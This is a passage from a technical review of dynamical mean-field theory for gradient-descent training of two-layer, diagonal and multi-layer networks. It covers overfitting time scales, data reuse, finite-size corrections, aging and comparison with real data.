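| $t\sim m$ | $a$ grows to order $\sqrt m$; fits the noise and loses the direction | $a$ grows until the network can fit all labels; the test error rises |

The large start skips the stage in which the hidden units turn towards the teacher. Its test error settles at

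$$\sigma^2+\langle g^2\rangle-\frac{\hat\psi'(0)^2}{\psi'(0)}+\hat a_0^2\,\big[\psi(1)-\psi'(0)\big],$$

which is $0.26+0.17\,\hat a_0^2$ in the example, compared with 0.09 for the small start. If $\hat a_0$ exceeds a threshold, the network already fits every label at times of order 1 and training ends there.

The threshold is easiest to see when the labels are pure noise. If the output weights are held at $\hat a\sqrt m$, the training error goes to zero for $\hat a$ above a critical value $\hat a_*$ and stays positive below it. For $\sigma=1$ and fewer examples than weights, $\hat a_*$ lies between 0 and 1 in wide networks. When $\hat a$ can change, it changes much more slowly than everything else, so the training error at each moment is close to the final error of a network with $\hat a$ frozen at its current value. Whether this approximation becomes exact at infinite width is an open question.

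Training on pure noise from a small initialization also has an intermediate stage. At times of order $\sqrt m$, the input weights move far from their initial values, but the training error hardly changes. During this stage, each unit follows the dynamics of a standard spherical spin-glass model, and the units influence one another only through $a(t)$.

### What is theorem, calculation and simulation

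| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| With a small start, training and test errors stay close while $t$ is much smaller than $m^{1/4}$ | Theorem for the actual network, with bounded and smooth functions |
| The two differential equations describe learning up to times of order $(\log m)^{1/3}$ | Theorem for the actual network |
| The output weights grow and overfitting starts at $t\sim m$ | Calculation in the Gaussian model; simulations of actual networks |
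| The hidden units lose the teacher's direction | Numerical solution of the equations in the Gaussian model |

The theorems show that overfitting cannot start immediately in a wide network, but they only cover times much shorter than the predicted one. For $m=10{,}000$, $m^{1/4}$ is 10. The rest relies on what Montanari and Urbani describe as a heuristic procedure. They guess how each quantity scales with $m$, check that the guess solves the equations to leading order, and compare it with numerical solutions. These solutions cover too narrow a range of widths to determine how abruptly overfitting sets in.

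The simulations are more reassuring about the Gaussian substitute. Montanari and Urbani trained actual two-layer networks with stochastic gradient descent, using 200 inputs in the runs with a teacher. The output weights and errors followed the DMFT curves well, although the theory assumes both the Gaussian substitute and gradient flow.

Widening a network on a fixed dataset may not postpone overfitting at all. Montanari and Urbani write that larger networks start to overfit later at a fixed number of examples per weight. But then a network that is twice as wide also has twice as much data, and the delay seems to come from the growth of the dataset. They also studied widening the network at a fixed $\alpha$, with pure-noise labels of variance 1 and output weights held at 1. The network can then fit the noise if $\alpha$ is below a limit, about 1.18 for very wide networks with the functions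 they chose. The time this takes, in the units used here, stays finite as $m$ grows.

### Directions that only reused data reveal

All of this assumes that the label has some linear correlation with the teacher's signal $v=w^*\cdot x$, so that $\hat\psi'(0)\neq0$. If the correlation is zero, $q=0$ solves Montanari and Urbani's equations at all times, and the student never finds the teacher's direction. Actual networks can find it if they reuse a batch, as Dandi and colleagues proved with the full, non-Gaussian DMFT equations.

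In the second step, the first step's contribution to each training signal passes through the non-linear function $\phi'$, so the gradient contains terms in $y^2$ and $y^3$ as well as $y$. For the cubic label $y=v^3-3v$ from the first section, the averages of $v\,y$ and $v\,y^2$ are zero, but the average of $v\,y^3$ is 324, so the second step moves the weights towards the teacher.

In general, two steps are enough to learn a direction if some polynomial of the label has a non-zero linear correlation with it. The theorem holds for every $\alpha>0$, assuming a suitable learning rate and weight decay and a smooth $\phi$ whose derivatives at zero are non-zero.

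One-pass training can't use these higher powers of the label. What matters there is the information exponent $\ell$, the lowest degree that appears when one expands the teacher function $g$ in Hermite polynomials, the standard polynomials for Gaussian variables. The cubic above has $\ell=3$. For $\ell>2$, ordinary one-pass training with one example per step needs on the order of $d^{\ell-1}$ examples to find the direction, and a smoothed version of the loss reduces this to $d^{\ell/2}$. For $d=5{,}000$, and ignoring constant factors, the counts are:

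| Information exponent $\ell$ | One pass | One pass, smoothed loss | Reused batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 3 | 25 million | 350,000 | 5,000 |
| 5 | $6\times10^{14}$ | $2\times10^{9}$ | 5,000 |

The last column applies to teachers that are not even functions of $v$. The counts are for finding the direction, meaning reaching an overlap with the teacher that does not vanish for large $d$. After that, the student can reach any desired accuracy with a number of fresh examples proportional to $d$. The result disproved a conjecture by Abbe and colleagues that reusing data could do no better than $d^{\ell/2}$.

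Symmetry limits what the student can learn, and not only when the label is an even function of a single signal. If the label is the product $v_1v_2v_3$ of three independent signals, flipping the signs of $v_1$ and $v_2$ leaves it unchanged, so no function of the label reveals $v_1$. If the label is $g(v_1)+g(v_2)$, for any $g$, exchanging the two signals also leaves it unchanged, and the student can learn at most the sum $v_1+v_2$ in a fixed number of steps. The plateau in Saad and Solla's one-pass solution has the same cause.

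In practice, the difference between one pass and several may be less sharp. Dandi and colleagues point out that real datasets contain many similar examples, so a single pass may behave partly like repeated training.

### Diagonal networks and the size of the starting weights

A simpler non-linear model shows more precisely how the starting weights select the solution. In a diagonal linear network, the student still predicts $Xw$, but each weight is a difference of two squares, $w=\frac12(a_+^2-a_-^2)$, and gradient flow acts on $a_+$ and $a_-$. Both start at the same value $b$. For this model, with squared error and weight decay $\kappa$, Nishiyama and Imaizumi (2025), in *Precise Dynamics of Diagonal Linear Networks*, derived the effective process of a typical weight:

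$$\frac{dw}{dt}=\sqrt{w^2+b^4e^{-2\kappa t}}\,\Big[\int_0^tR_\Delta(t,s)\,\big(w^*-w(s)\big)\,ds+\xi(t)\Big]-\kappa w,\qquad \langle\xi(t)\xi(t')\rangle=\frac1\alpha C_\Delta(t,t').$$

The bracket is the gradient from linear regression, and the square root is a learning rate that depends on the weight. Unlike in the perceptron, the equation for the weights is non-linear and the one for the examples is linear.

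If $b$ is large, the square root is about $b^2$ for every weight, so the student behaves like linear regression sped up by a factor $b^2$. Without weight decay and with $\alpha<1$, it ends close to the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. If $b$ is small, weights near zero barely grow, and the student ends close to the solution with the smallest sum of absolute weights, which favours weights that are exactly zero. A smaller $b$ therefore gives a lower final test error when the teacher has few non-zero weights. In simulations with 500 weights, 10% of them non-zero in the teacher, and $\alpha=0.5$, the final errors matched the theory closely.

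However, a smaller initial scale $b$ slows training, because the training error decays as $e^{-2ct}$ and the rate $c$ falls with $b$. A small $b$ also produces a plateau, after which the student learns the weights one at a time. With unlimited data, a weight becomes active at about $t=2\ln(1/b)/(|w^*|-\kappa)$. For $b=0.01$ and no weight decay, this is about 9 for $w^*=1$ and 18 for $w^*=0.5$.

Weight decay can eventually undo the effect of a large initialisation. The factor $e^{-2\kappa t}$ makes the square root depend on $w$ from about $t=2\ln(b)/\kappa$. For $b=10$ and $\kappa=0.1$, that is $t\approx46$, whereas the student has fitted the data by a time of order 0.01. If the data are scarce, the student first fits the labels but generalises badly, and much later switches quickly to a sparse solution that generalises well. This resembles grokking, the sudden late improvement seen in some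 neural networks.

So late training helps in this model but hurts in Montanari and Urbani's. The difference is plausible, since weight decay here pushes the student towards the kind of teacher that generated the labels, whereas their network has no weight decay and its output weights keep growing as it fits noise.

Nishiyama and Imaizumi derived the equations with a path integral and proved them only for a truncated network, in which the squares stop growing beyond a fixed size. They calculated the final solutions and rates but did not prove them. In *High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, García Malaxechebarría, Paquette and colleagues (2026) analysed the stochastic version. They approximated SGD by a stochastic differential equation and obtained the test error over time from a deterministic partial differential equation. With a suitable parametrisation, the error converges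 to zero exponentially fast with high probability.

### Starting from an estimate of the teacher

When the label is symmetric in $v$, as in phase retrieval, a fixed number of steps from random weights learns nothing about the teacher $w^*$. A common remedy is to start from the leading eigenvector of $\sum_\mu T_0(y_\mu)\,x_\mu x_\mu^\top$, where $T_0$ is a chosen non-negative function. In phase retrieval, inputs with large labels lie more along $\pm w^*$, so an increasing $T_0$ makes this eigenvector point roughly along $\pm w^*$.

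Such a start depends on the data, which violates one of the standard assumptions of DMFT. Chen and Shen (2025), in *Learning single index model with gradient descent*, extended the theorem to this case for students and teachers with a single direction. A typical weight now starts at $c\,w^*$ plus Gaussian noise of variance $1-c^2$, where $c$ is the overlap of the estimate with the teacher. This noise is correlated with the noise in later steps. The signal of a training example gains one extra term:

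$$u(t)=z(t)-\frac\eta\alpha\sum_{s<t}R(t,s)\,\ell'\big(u(s)\big)+R_0(t)\,T(y)\,z(0).$$

$R_0(t)$ is the response of a weight at step $t$ to a change in its starting value, and $T(y)$ increases with the influence $T_0(y)$ that the example had on the estimate. The extra term is a later effect of the estimation step.

Chen and Shen also proved that if training enters a region where the loss is strongly convex after a fixed number of steps, the effective process converges exponentially fast and a closed set of equations describes the final weights. For noiseless phase retrieval with a truncated loss, they showed that this condition holds when $\alpha$ is large enough. The student then recovers the teacher, and the test error goes to zero. They did not calculate how large $\alpha$ has to be, so the result can't be compared directly with the values of $\alpha$ that gradient descent needed from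 random starts.

### Several layers and growing widths

*Precise gradient descent training dynamics for finite-width multi-layer neural networks* (Han and Imaizumi, 2025) proves the most general result for deeper networks. The theorem covers networks of any fixed depth and width, with all layers trained by gradient descent. A single-index teacher generates the labels, and the inputs are independent but need not be Gaussian. In the limit, the first-layer weights fluctuate like Gaussian variables, as in the models above. The deeper layers contain only a fixed number of weights, and each weight's gradient is averaged over all examples, so these weights follow a deterministic path.

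Let $N_t$ be the part of the network above the first layer at step $t$. The errors are then

$$E_{\text{test}}(t)=\big\langle\big(y-N_t(z(t))\big)^2\big\rangle,\qquad E_{\text{train}}(t)=\big\langle\big(y-N_t(u(t))\big)^2\big\rangle,$$

where $z(t)$ is the list of Gaussian signals that a fresh input produces in the first layer, and $u(t)$ is the corresponding list for a training example, including its echoes. Han and Imaizumi also show how to estimate the test error at every step from the training data alone, without knowing the teacher, which extends the echo correction of Han and Xu to neural networks.

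Their theorem also implies that the trained network depends on a fresh input only through a few directions, each a combination of the teacher's direction and the initial weights, plus Gaussian noise. Training many layers therefore does not let the network use anything else in the input. This result holds for the actual non-linear network, unlike Montanari and Urbani's calculation. But it covers only a fixed number of training steps, so it does not determine when overfitting starts in a wide network.

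Han and Imaizumi argue that a fixed width is closer to practice than infinite width. ResNet-152, an image classifier, has at most 2,048 units per layer, while its inputs have about 150,000 components and its training set has 1.3 million images. This comparison supports treating the width as smaller than the number of inputs, but 2,048 is still large for a fixed-width limit.

If the width grows in proportion to $d$, the equations become much harder. Networks with quadratic units show why. The sum of their outputs is $x^\top Sx$, where $S$ is a $d\times d$ matrix built from the weights. For a teacher of the same form with matrix $S^*$, Gaussian inputs and $D=S-S^*$, the test error is

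$$E_{\text{test}}=\sigma^2+\frac{1}{d^2}\Big[2\,\mathrm{Tr}\,D^2+(\mathrm{Tr}\,D)^2\Big].$$

With a fixed number of units, a few overlaps determine both traces. When the number of units grows with $d$, the analysis has to track how the whole matrix $S$ approaches $S^*$. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (2026) derives DMFT equations for gradient flow in this regime, though several steps are not rigorous. The paper suggests that no finite set of summary quantities can replace these equations and still predict the test error.

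### What these models leave out

In all of these models the inputs are unstructured, with independent components, and training only has to find a few directions, a sparse set of weights or, in the quadratic case, a matrix. Features in image or language models build on one another across layers, but learning a single-index teacher doesn't require this. Even Han and Imaizumi's deep network learns a function of a few projections of the input, which a network with one hidden layer could also approximate.

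The architectures are also much simpler than those in use, with no attention, normalisation layers or weights shared between positions. Montanari and Urbani fix the length of every unit's input weights and start all output weights at the same value, which makes the units interchangeable. They expect similar time scales for teachers with several directions but did not work out that case, because breaking the symmetry between directions takes a time that grows with $\log d$.

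Training is plain gradient descent or SGD, whereas adaptive optimisers such as Adam rescale each weight's step by its past gradients. Rescaling of this kind changed the final solution in a diagonal network, where the step already depends on the size of the weight, so results for gradient descent may not carry over to adaptive optimisers.

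## How far do the predictions hold at finite size, at long times and on real data?

The DMFT equations describe an infinitely large model, trained for a time that doesn't grow with its size, on data from a known random distribution. The assumption of infinite size causes the least trouble. The theory fails at long training times in some non-convex problems, and on real data the predictions depend heavily on how the labels relate to the inputs.

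### Finite size

Simulations match the theory at sizes that a laptop can handle. All of these used synthetic inputs:

| Work | Problem | Parameters $d$ | Examples $n$ | What matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heimel and Coolen | Perceptron | 6,000 | 1,500 to 24,000 | Training and test errors of single runs |
| Mignacco and colleagues | Two clusters, logistic loss | 500 | 1,000 | Errors at three batch sizes |
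| Kramp and colleagues | Regression with thermal noise | 100 | 100 | Test error averaged over 100,000 datasets |
| Nishiyama and Imaizumi | Logistic regression with SGD | 1,024 | 2,048 | Training and test errors |
| Panahi | Perceptron, smoothed ReLU | 2,000 | 2,000 | Size of the fluctuations over 100,000 runs |

A match with single runs is stronger evidence for the theory than a match with an average over 100,000 datasets, because averaging hides the scatter between runs. For linear regression with Gaussian inputs, exact formulas give the size of the $1/\sqrt d$ scatter and the $1/d$ shift of the average.

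Without label noise and with $\alpha<1$, the final excess error is the share of the teacher vector's squared norm that lies outside a random subspace. Its average is exactly $1-\alpha$ at every size, and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{2\alpha(1-\alpha)/(d+2)}$. At $\alpha=0.5$, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.07 for $d=100$ and 0.007 for $d=10{,}000$.

With more examples than parameters, label noise leaves an average excess error of $\sigma^2d/(n-d-1)$, while DMFT predicts $\sigma^2d/(n-d)$. For $\sigma^2=0.1$ and $\alpha=1.1$, the prediction is 1.00, but the exact average is 1.11 at $d=100$ and 1.01 at $d=1{,}000$. Near the interpolation threshold, the relative error of the prediction therefore depends on $n-d$. The prediction is 10% too low both for 100 parameters and 110 examples and for 10,000 parameters and 10,010 examples.

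Convergence to the infinite-size limit is slower for power-law data. If $\lambda_k\propto k^{-\nu}$ and the teacher's weights have equal variance, a model with $d$ directions omits the signal that an infinite model would have in the remaining directions. For $\nu=1.5$, the missing signal is 7.6% of the total at $d=100$ and 2.4% at $d=1{,}000$. In Kramp and colleagues' formula for the error at the best stopping time, the resulting correction falls as $d^{-(\nu-1)}$, or $d^{-1/2}$ for $\nu=1.5$.

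Panahi's comparison theorem, which has random memory kernels, also leads to a general way to compute finite-size corrections. One solves the DMFT equations, recalculates the overlaps from finite samples of the resulting trajectories, and puts these fluctuating values back into the equations. Panahi expects $r$ rounds of this to reduce the error in the statistics to order $n^{-r}$. For the perceptron, the first round needs only a fixed number of extra Gaussian variables, independent of $d$.

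The scheme relies on the unproved step of setting a parameter $z$ to $\sqrt{-1}$. He calculates a statistic $H$ at $z=0$ and $z=1$ and estimates its value at $z=\sqrt{-1}$ as $2H(0)-H(1)$, which works because $H$ depends only on $z^2$. The correction is small in his example. He warns that higher-order terms may dominate, and DMFT may fail, if the number of training steps or hidden units grows in proportion to $n$.

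### Which limit comes first

DMFT takes the system size to infinity first and then lets the training time grow. A real run continues training at a fixed size, which corresponds to the opposite order of limits.

For linear regression away from the threshold, the two orders of limits give the same final error. The lasting memory of the starting weights that Li and Goldenfeld call broken ergodicity also exists at finite size, since $n$ examples span at most $n$ directions. At $\alpha=1$ with label noise, DMFT predicts an error that grows as $\sqrt t$ without bound. In a finite system, the smallest eigenvalue is of order $1/d^2$ instead of zero, so the growth stops at a time of order $d^2$, or roughly 10,000 for $d=100$.

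Phase retrieval shows a starker difference. Suppose the labels are $v^2$, where $v$ is the teacher's signal, and the loss is $\frac12(u^2-v^2)^2$. A student with random starting weights has an overlap $m$ of about $1/\sqrt d$ with the teacher. In the limit this is zero, and by symmetry it stays zero at every fixed time. A finite student with enough data does find the teacher, up to a sign. So

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\lim_{d\to\infty}|m(t)|=0,\qquad \lim_{d\to\infty}\lim_{t\to\infty}|m(t)|=1 .$$

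Han (2025), in *Long-Time Dynamics and Universality of Nonconvex Gradient Descent*, describes the stages of this escape. In the first few steps, the part of the student orthogonal to the teacher shrinks to $1/\sqrt3$ of the teacher's length. The overlap then grows by a factor of $1+4\eta$ per step, where $\eta$ is the step size, until the student turns towards the teacher and the error falls exponentially. At $\eta=0.1$, the overlap takes about 14 steps to grow from $1/\sqrt d$ to order one for $d=10{,}000$, and 21 for $d=1{,}000{,}000$. DMFT can therefore fail within a few dozen steps. A common remedy is to start the equations from a small non-zero overlap; Kamali and Urbani used $10^{-4}$.

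### Aging

Another difficulty at long times is aging, which means that the response to a push depends on how long training has already run. Linear regression doesn't age, because its response $R(t,t')$ depends only on $t-t'$. A single weight that follows gradient flow on the loss $w^4/4$ from $w=1$ does:

$$R(t,t')=\left(\frac{1+2t'}{1+2t}\right)^{3/2}.$$

The effect of a push takes about 6 time units to halve if the push comes at time 10, and about 590 if it comes at time 1,000.

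In high-dimensional non-convex problems, the many local minima and saddle points produce aging. The standard test is to plot the correlation $C(t_w+\tau,t_w)$ against $\tau$ for several waiting times $t_w$. *Exploring high-dimensional random landscapes* (2025) does this for a spherical $p$-spin model by integrating the DMFT equations up to times of order 1,000. Above a critical temperature the curves collapse onto one as $t_w$ grows, but at the critical temperature they don't. Gradient descent from a random start approaches a threshold energy, the level at which local minima first appear as the energy decreases. The minima there trap it, although lower ones exist.

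Analytical theories of aging split the effective process into fast and slow parts. In *Dynamical Mean-Field Theory and Aging Dynamics* (2020), the fast parts of the noise and the memory depend only on time differences, while the slow parts age. If the two time scales are well separated, this split gives equations for the long-time state and links them to replica calculations.

It is unclear how widely such theories hold. According to *Gradient descent dynamics and the jamming transition in infinite dimensions* (2022), Cugliandolo and Kurchan fully solved the aging of gradient descent for the pure $p$-spin model, but the problem remains open for more general models. Their solution assumes that the system eventually forgets any given earlier state. Studies of mixed $p$-spin models suggest that gradient descent from a random start never entirely forgets where it began. The 2022 paper's numerical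 results were inconclusive on this point.

There is therefore no general formula for the data ratio above which gradient descent escapes bad minima. Estimates such as Kamali and Urbani's threshold of 2.28 depend on extrapolating from finite times.

### What has been proved for long times

Chen and Shen derived closed equations for the final weights that hold under several conditions. One is that $R(t+s,t)$ approaches a function of $s$ alone, which amounts to the absence of aging. Another is exponentially fast convergence, but the derivation still works if the distance to the final state shrinks faster than $1/t$. Chen and Shen proved that strongly convex problems meet all the conditions, which confirmed a claim by Celentano and colleagues. Noiseless regression at $\alpha=1$ does not meet them, because its typical weight error shrinks only as $t^{-1/4}$.

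Han covers much longer times, but only when the data ratio $\alpha$ grows with the system. For labels that depend on one projection of the input, he compares gradient descent with a simpler process $\bar w(t)$, which is gradient descent on the test error for Gaussian inputs. That process always stays a combination of the starting weights and the teacher, so two numbers per step describe it. Apart from powers of $\log n$, the result is

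$$\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\,\big|w(t)-\bar w(t)\big|\;\lesssim\;\frac{M_t}{\sqrt{\min(d,\alpha)}} .$$

The factor $M_t$ measures how much the dynamics amplify small deviations. In general it can grow exponentially with $t$, which limits the theorem to a small multiple of $\log d$ steps. Han argues that no general theorem can do better, because non-convex gradient descent may diverge soon after that. If $\bar w$ converges to the teacher after a search phase that isn't too long or unstable, $M_t$ stays small enough for the bound to hold for up to $n^{100}$ steps, which is longer than any practical run.

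At large $\alpha$ this description agrees with DMFT. Han proves that, over any fixed number of steps, the memory terms and the noise in the weight equation vanish as $\alpha$ grows, so each weight follows a deterministic path. In regression, they vanish because both carry a factor $1/\alpha$. At fixed $\alpha$, gradient descent doesn't concentrate around any deterministic vector, and Han lists long-time conditions for DMFT in that regime as an open problem.

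Long times also weaken universality. In phase retrieval, the overlap grows by a factor of about $\sqrt d$ during the search, and deviations from the Gaussian path grow by the same factor. Limited data cause an initial deviation of order $1/\sqrt\alpha$, which grows to $\sqrt{d/\alpha}$ and is small only if $\alpha$ is much larger than $d$. Skewed inputs cause an initial deviation of order $1/\sqrt d$, which grows to order one. Accordingly, Han's theorem for non-Gaussian inputs requires zero skewness and an $\alpha$ that exceeds $d$ by a power of $\log n$. For Gaussian inputs, a much smaller $\alpha$ is enough.

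His simulations used 3,000 examples and averaged over 50 runs. With 50 parameters, random $\pm1$ inputs behaved like Gaussian ones, while skewed inputs from an exponential distribution did not. With 100 or 150 parameters, neither matched the Gaussian curve. Han conjectures that these limits are real and not artefacts of the proof.

### Real data

One can apply the theory to a real dataset by using a separate effective process for each direction of the inputs. This requires the variance $\lambda_k$ and the teacher's weight $w_k^*$ along each direction. One can estimate $w_k^*$ by projecting the labels onto the eigenvectors of the measured covariance. The part of the labels that no linear function can fit counts as noise. These measurements need many more examples than the training set contains, because a small sample spreads the eigenvalues out.

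Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021) ran this kind of test on kernel regression with pairs of handwritten digits. Their formula for the final test error, evaluated with the measured spectrum, agreed closely with experiment. The model needed fewer examples to tell 0 from 1 than to tell 8 from 9, because the labels of the easier task lie more along the kernel's leading directions. Kramp and colleagues show that their DMFT equations lead to the same formula at late times without thermal noise. The digit experiments therefore support the theory's late-time prediction but do not test its predicted curves over training time.

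A theory that assumes random rotations can't distinguish the two digit tasks if their inputs have the same spectrum. The two-group example from the kernel section, with 100 strong directions and 10,000 weak ones, shows how much this can matter. With 1,000 examples and no label noise, the final test error is:

| Where the teacher's signal lies | Test error |
|---|---|
| Entirely in the strong directions | 0.01 |
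| Half in each group (random rotation) | 0.50 |
| Entirely in the weak directions | 0.99 |

The spectrum is the same in all three rows. If real labels tend to follow the strong directions, a prediction based on the spectrum alone is too pessimistic. Measuring $w_k^*$ corrects this, but the equations still treat the features as Gaussian.

For neural networks on images, one available comparison is qualitative. *High-Dimensional Non-Convex Landscapes and Gradient Descent Dynamics* (2023) sets the training of deep networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, beside the aging of glassy models. One of the quantities it examines is the average squared distance that the weights move after a waiting time $t_w$, which the correlation function determines:

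$$C(t_w+\tau,t_w+\tau)+C(t_w,t_w)-2\,C(t_w+\tau,t_w).$$

Networks with too few parameters to fit the data aged and converged slowly to bad minima. Overparameterised networks went through a search phase and then a convergence phase. This behaviour resembles that of the solvable models, but the comparison doesn't test a DMFT prediction for the network's own loss curve. The paper calls closing the gap between such toy models and real networks an important open problem.

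### Cheaper methods for the same question

Several other methods also give exact learning curves in the large-size limit, and each is cheaper than DMFT where it applies:

| Method | Where it applies | What one has to compute |
|---|---|---|
| Random matrix theory | Linear models, including reused data | One or two integrals over eigenvalues |
| One-pass differential equations | Many losses, but each example used once | A few numbers, or a small matrix for each input direction |
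| Large-$\alpha$ recursion (Han) | Reused data, with $\alpha$ growing | Two numbers per step |
| DMFT | Reused data at fixed $\alpha$, smooth losses | Tables over all pairs of times |

Random matrix theory is the better tool for linear regression, since the test error follows from the eigenvalue density. The eigenvalues alone don't determine the test error in random-feature models, as Bordelon and Pehlevan stress, but Atanasov and colleagues handled that case with random matrix methods too.

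One-pass equations are also easy to solve, and Collins-Woodfin and colleagues use standard numerical solvers for theirs. But these equations don't capture the benefit of training on the same data repeatedly. With two examples per parameter and $\sigma^2=0.1$, a single pass at the best constant learning rate leaves an excess error of 0.20, while full-batch training to convergence leaves 0.10.

DMFT is needed when the loss is not quadratic, the data are reused and $\alpha$ is fixed, because the gap between training and test error then depends on the whole history through $R(t,t')$. The same is true of the energy at which gradient flow stalls in a random landscape. For a random energy $H$ on the unit sphere whose covariance at two points $x$ and $y$ is $d\,g(x\cdot y)$, Montanari and Urbani give

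$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\lim_{d\to\infty}\frac{H(t)}{d}=-\lim_{t\to\infty}\int_0^t g'\big(C(t,s)\big)\,R(t,s)\,ds .$$

No set of quantities at a single time is enough to evaluate this integral.

The computation needed to solve the DMFT equations doesn't depend on $n$ or $d$, but direct simulation can still take less. A single forward sweep, which *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) also describes, takes about $10^{10}$ operations for 1,000 time steps and 10,000 sampled paths. Full-batch gradient descent takes about $2nd$ multiplications per step, so 1,000 steps with 1,000 parameters and 2,000 examples take $4\times10^9$, and the result is typically within a few per cent of the limit. With 10,000 parameters and 20,000 examples, the simulation takes $4\times10^{11}$, about 40 times as many as DMFT.
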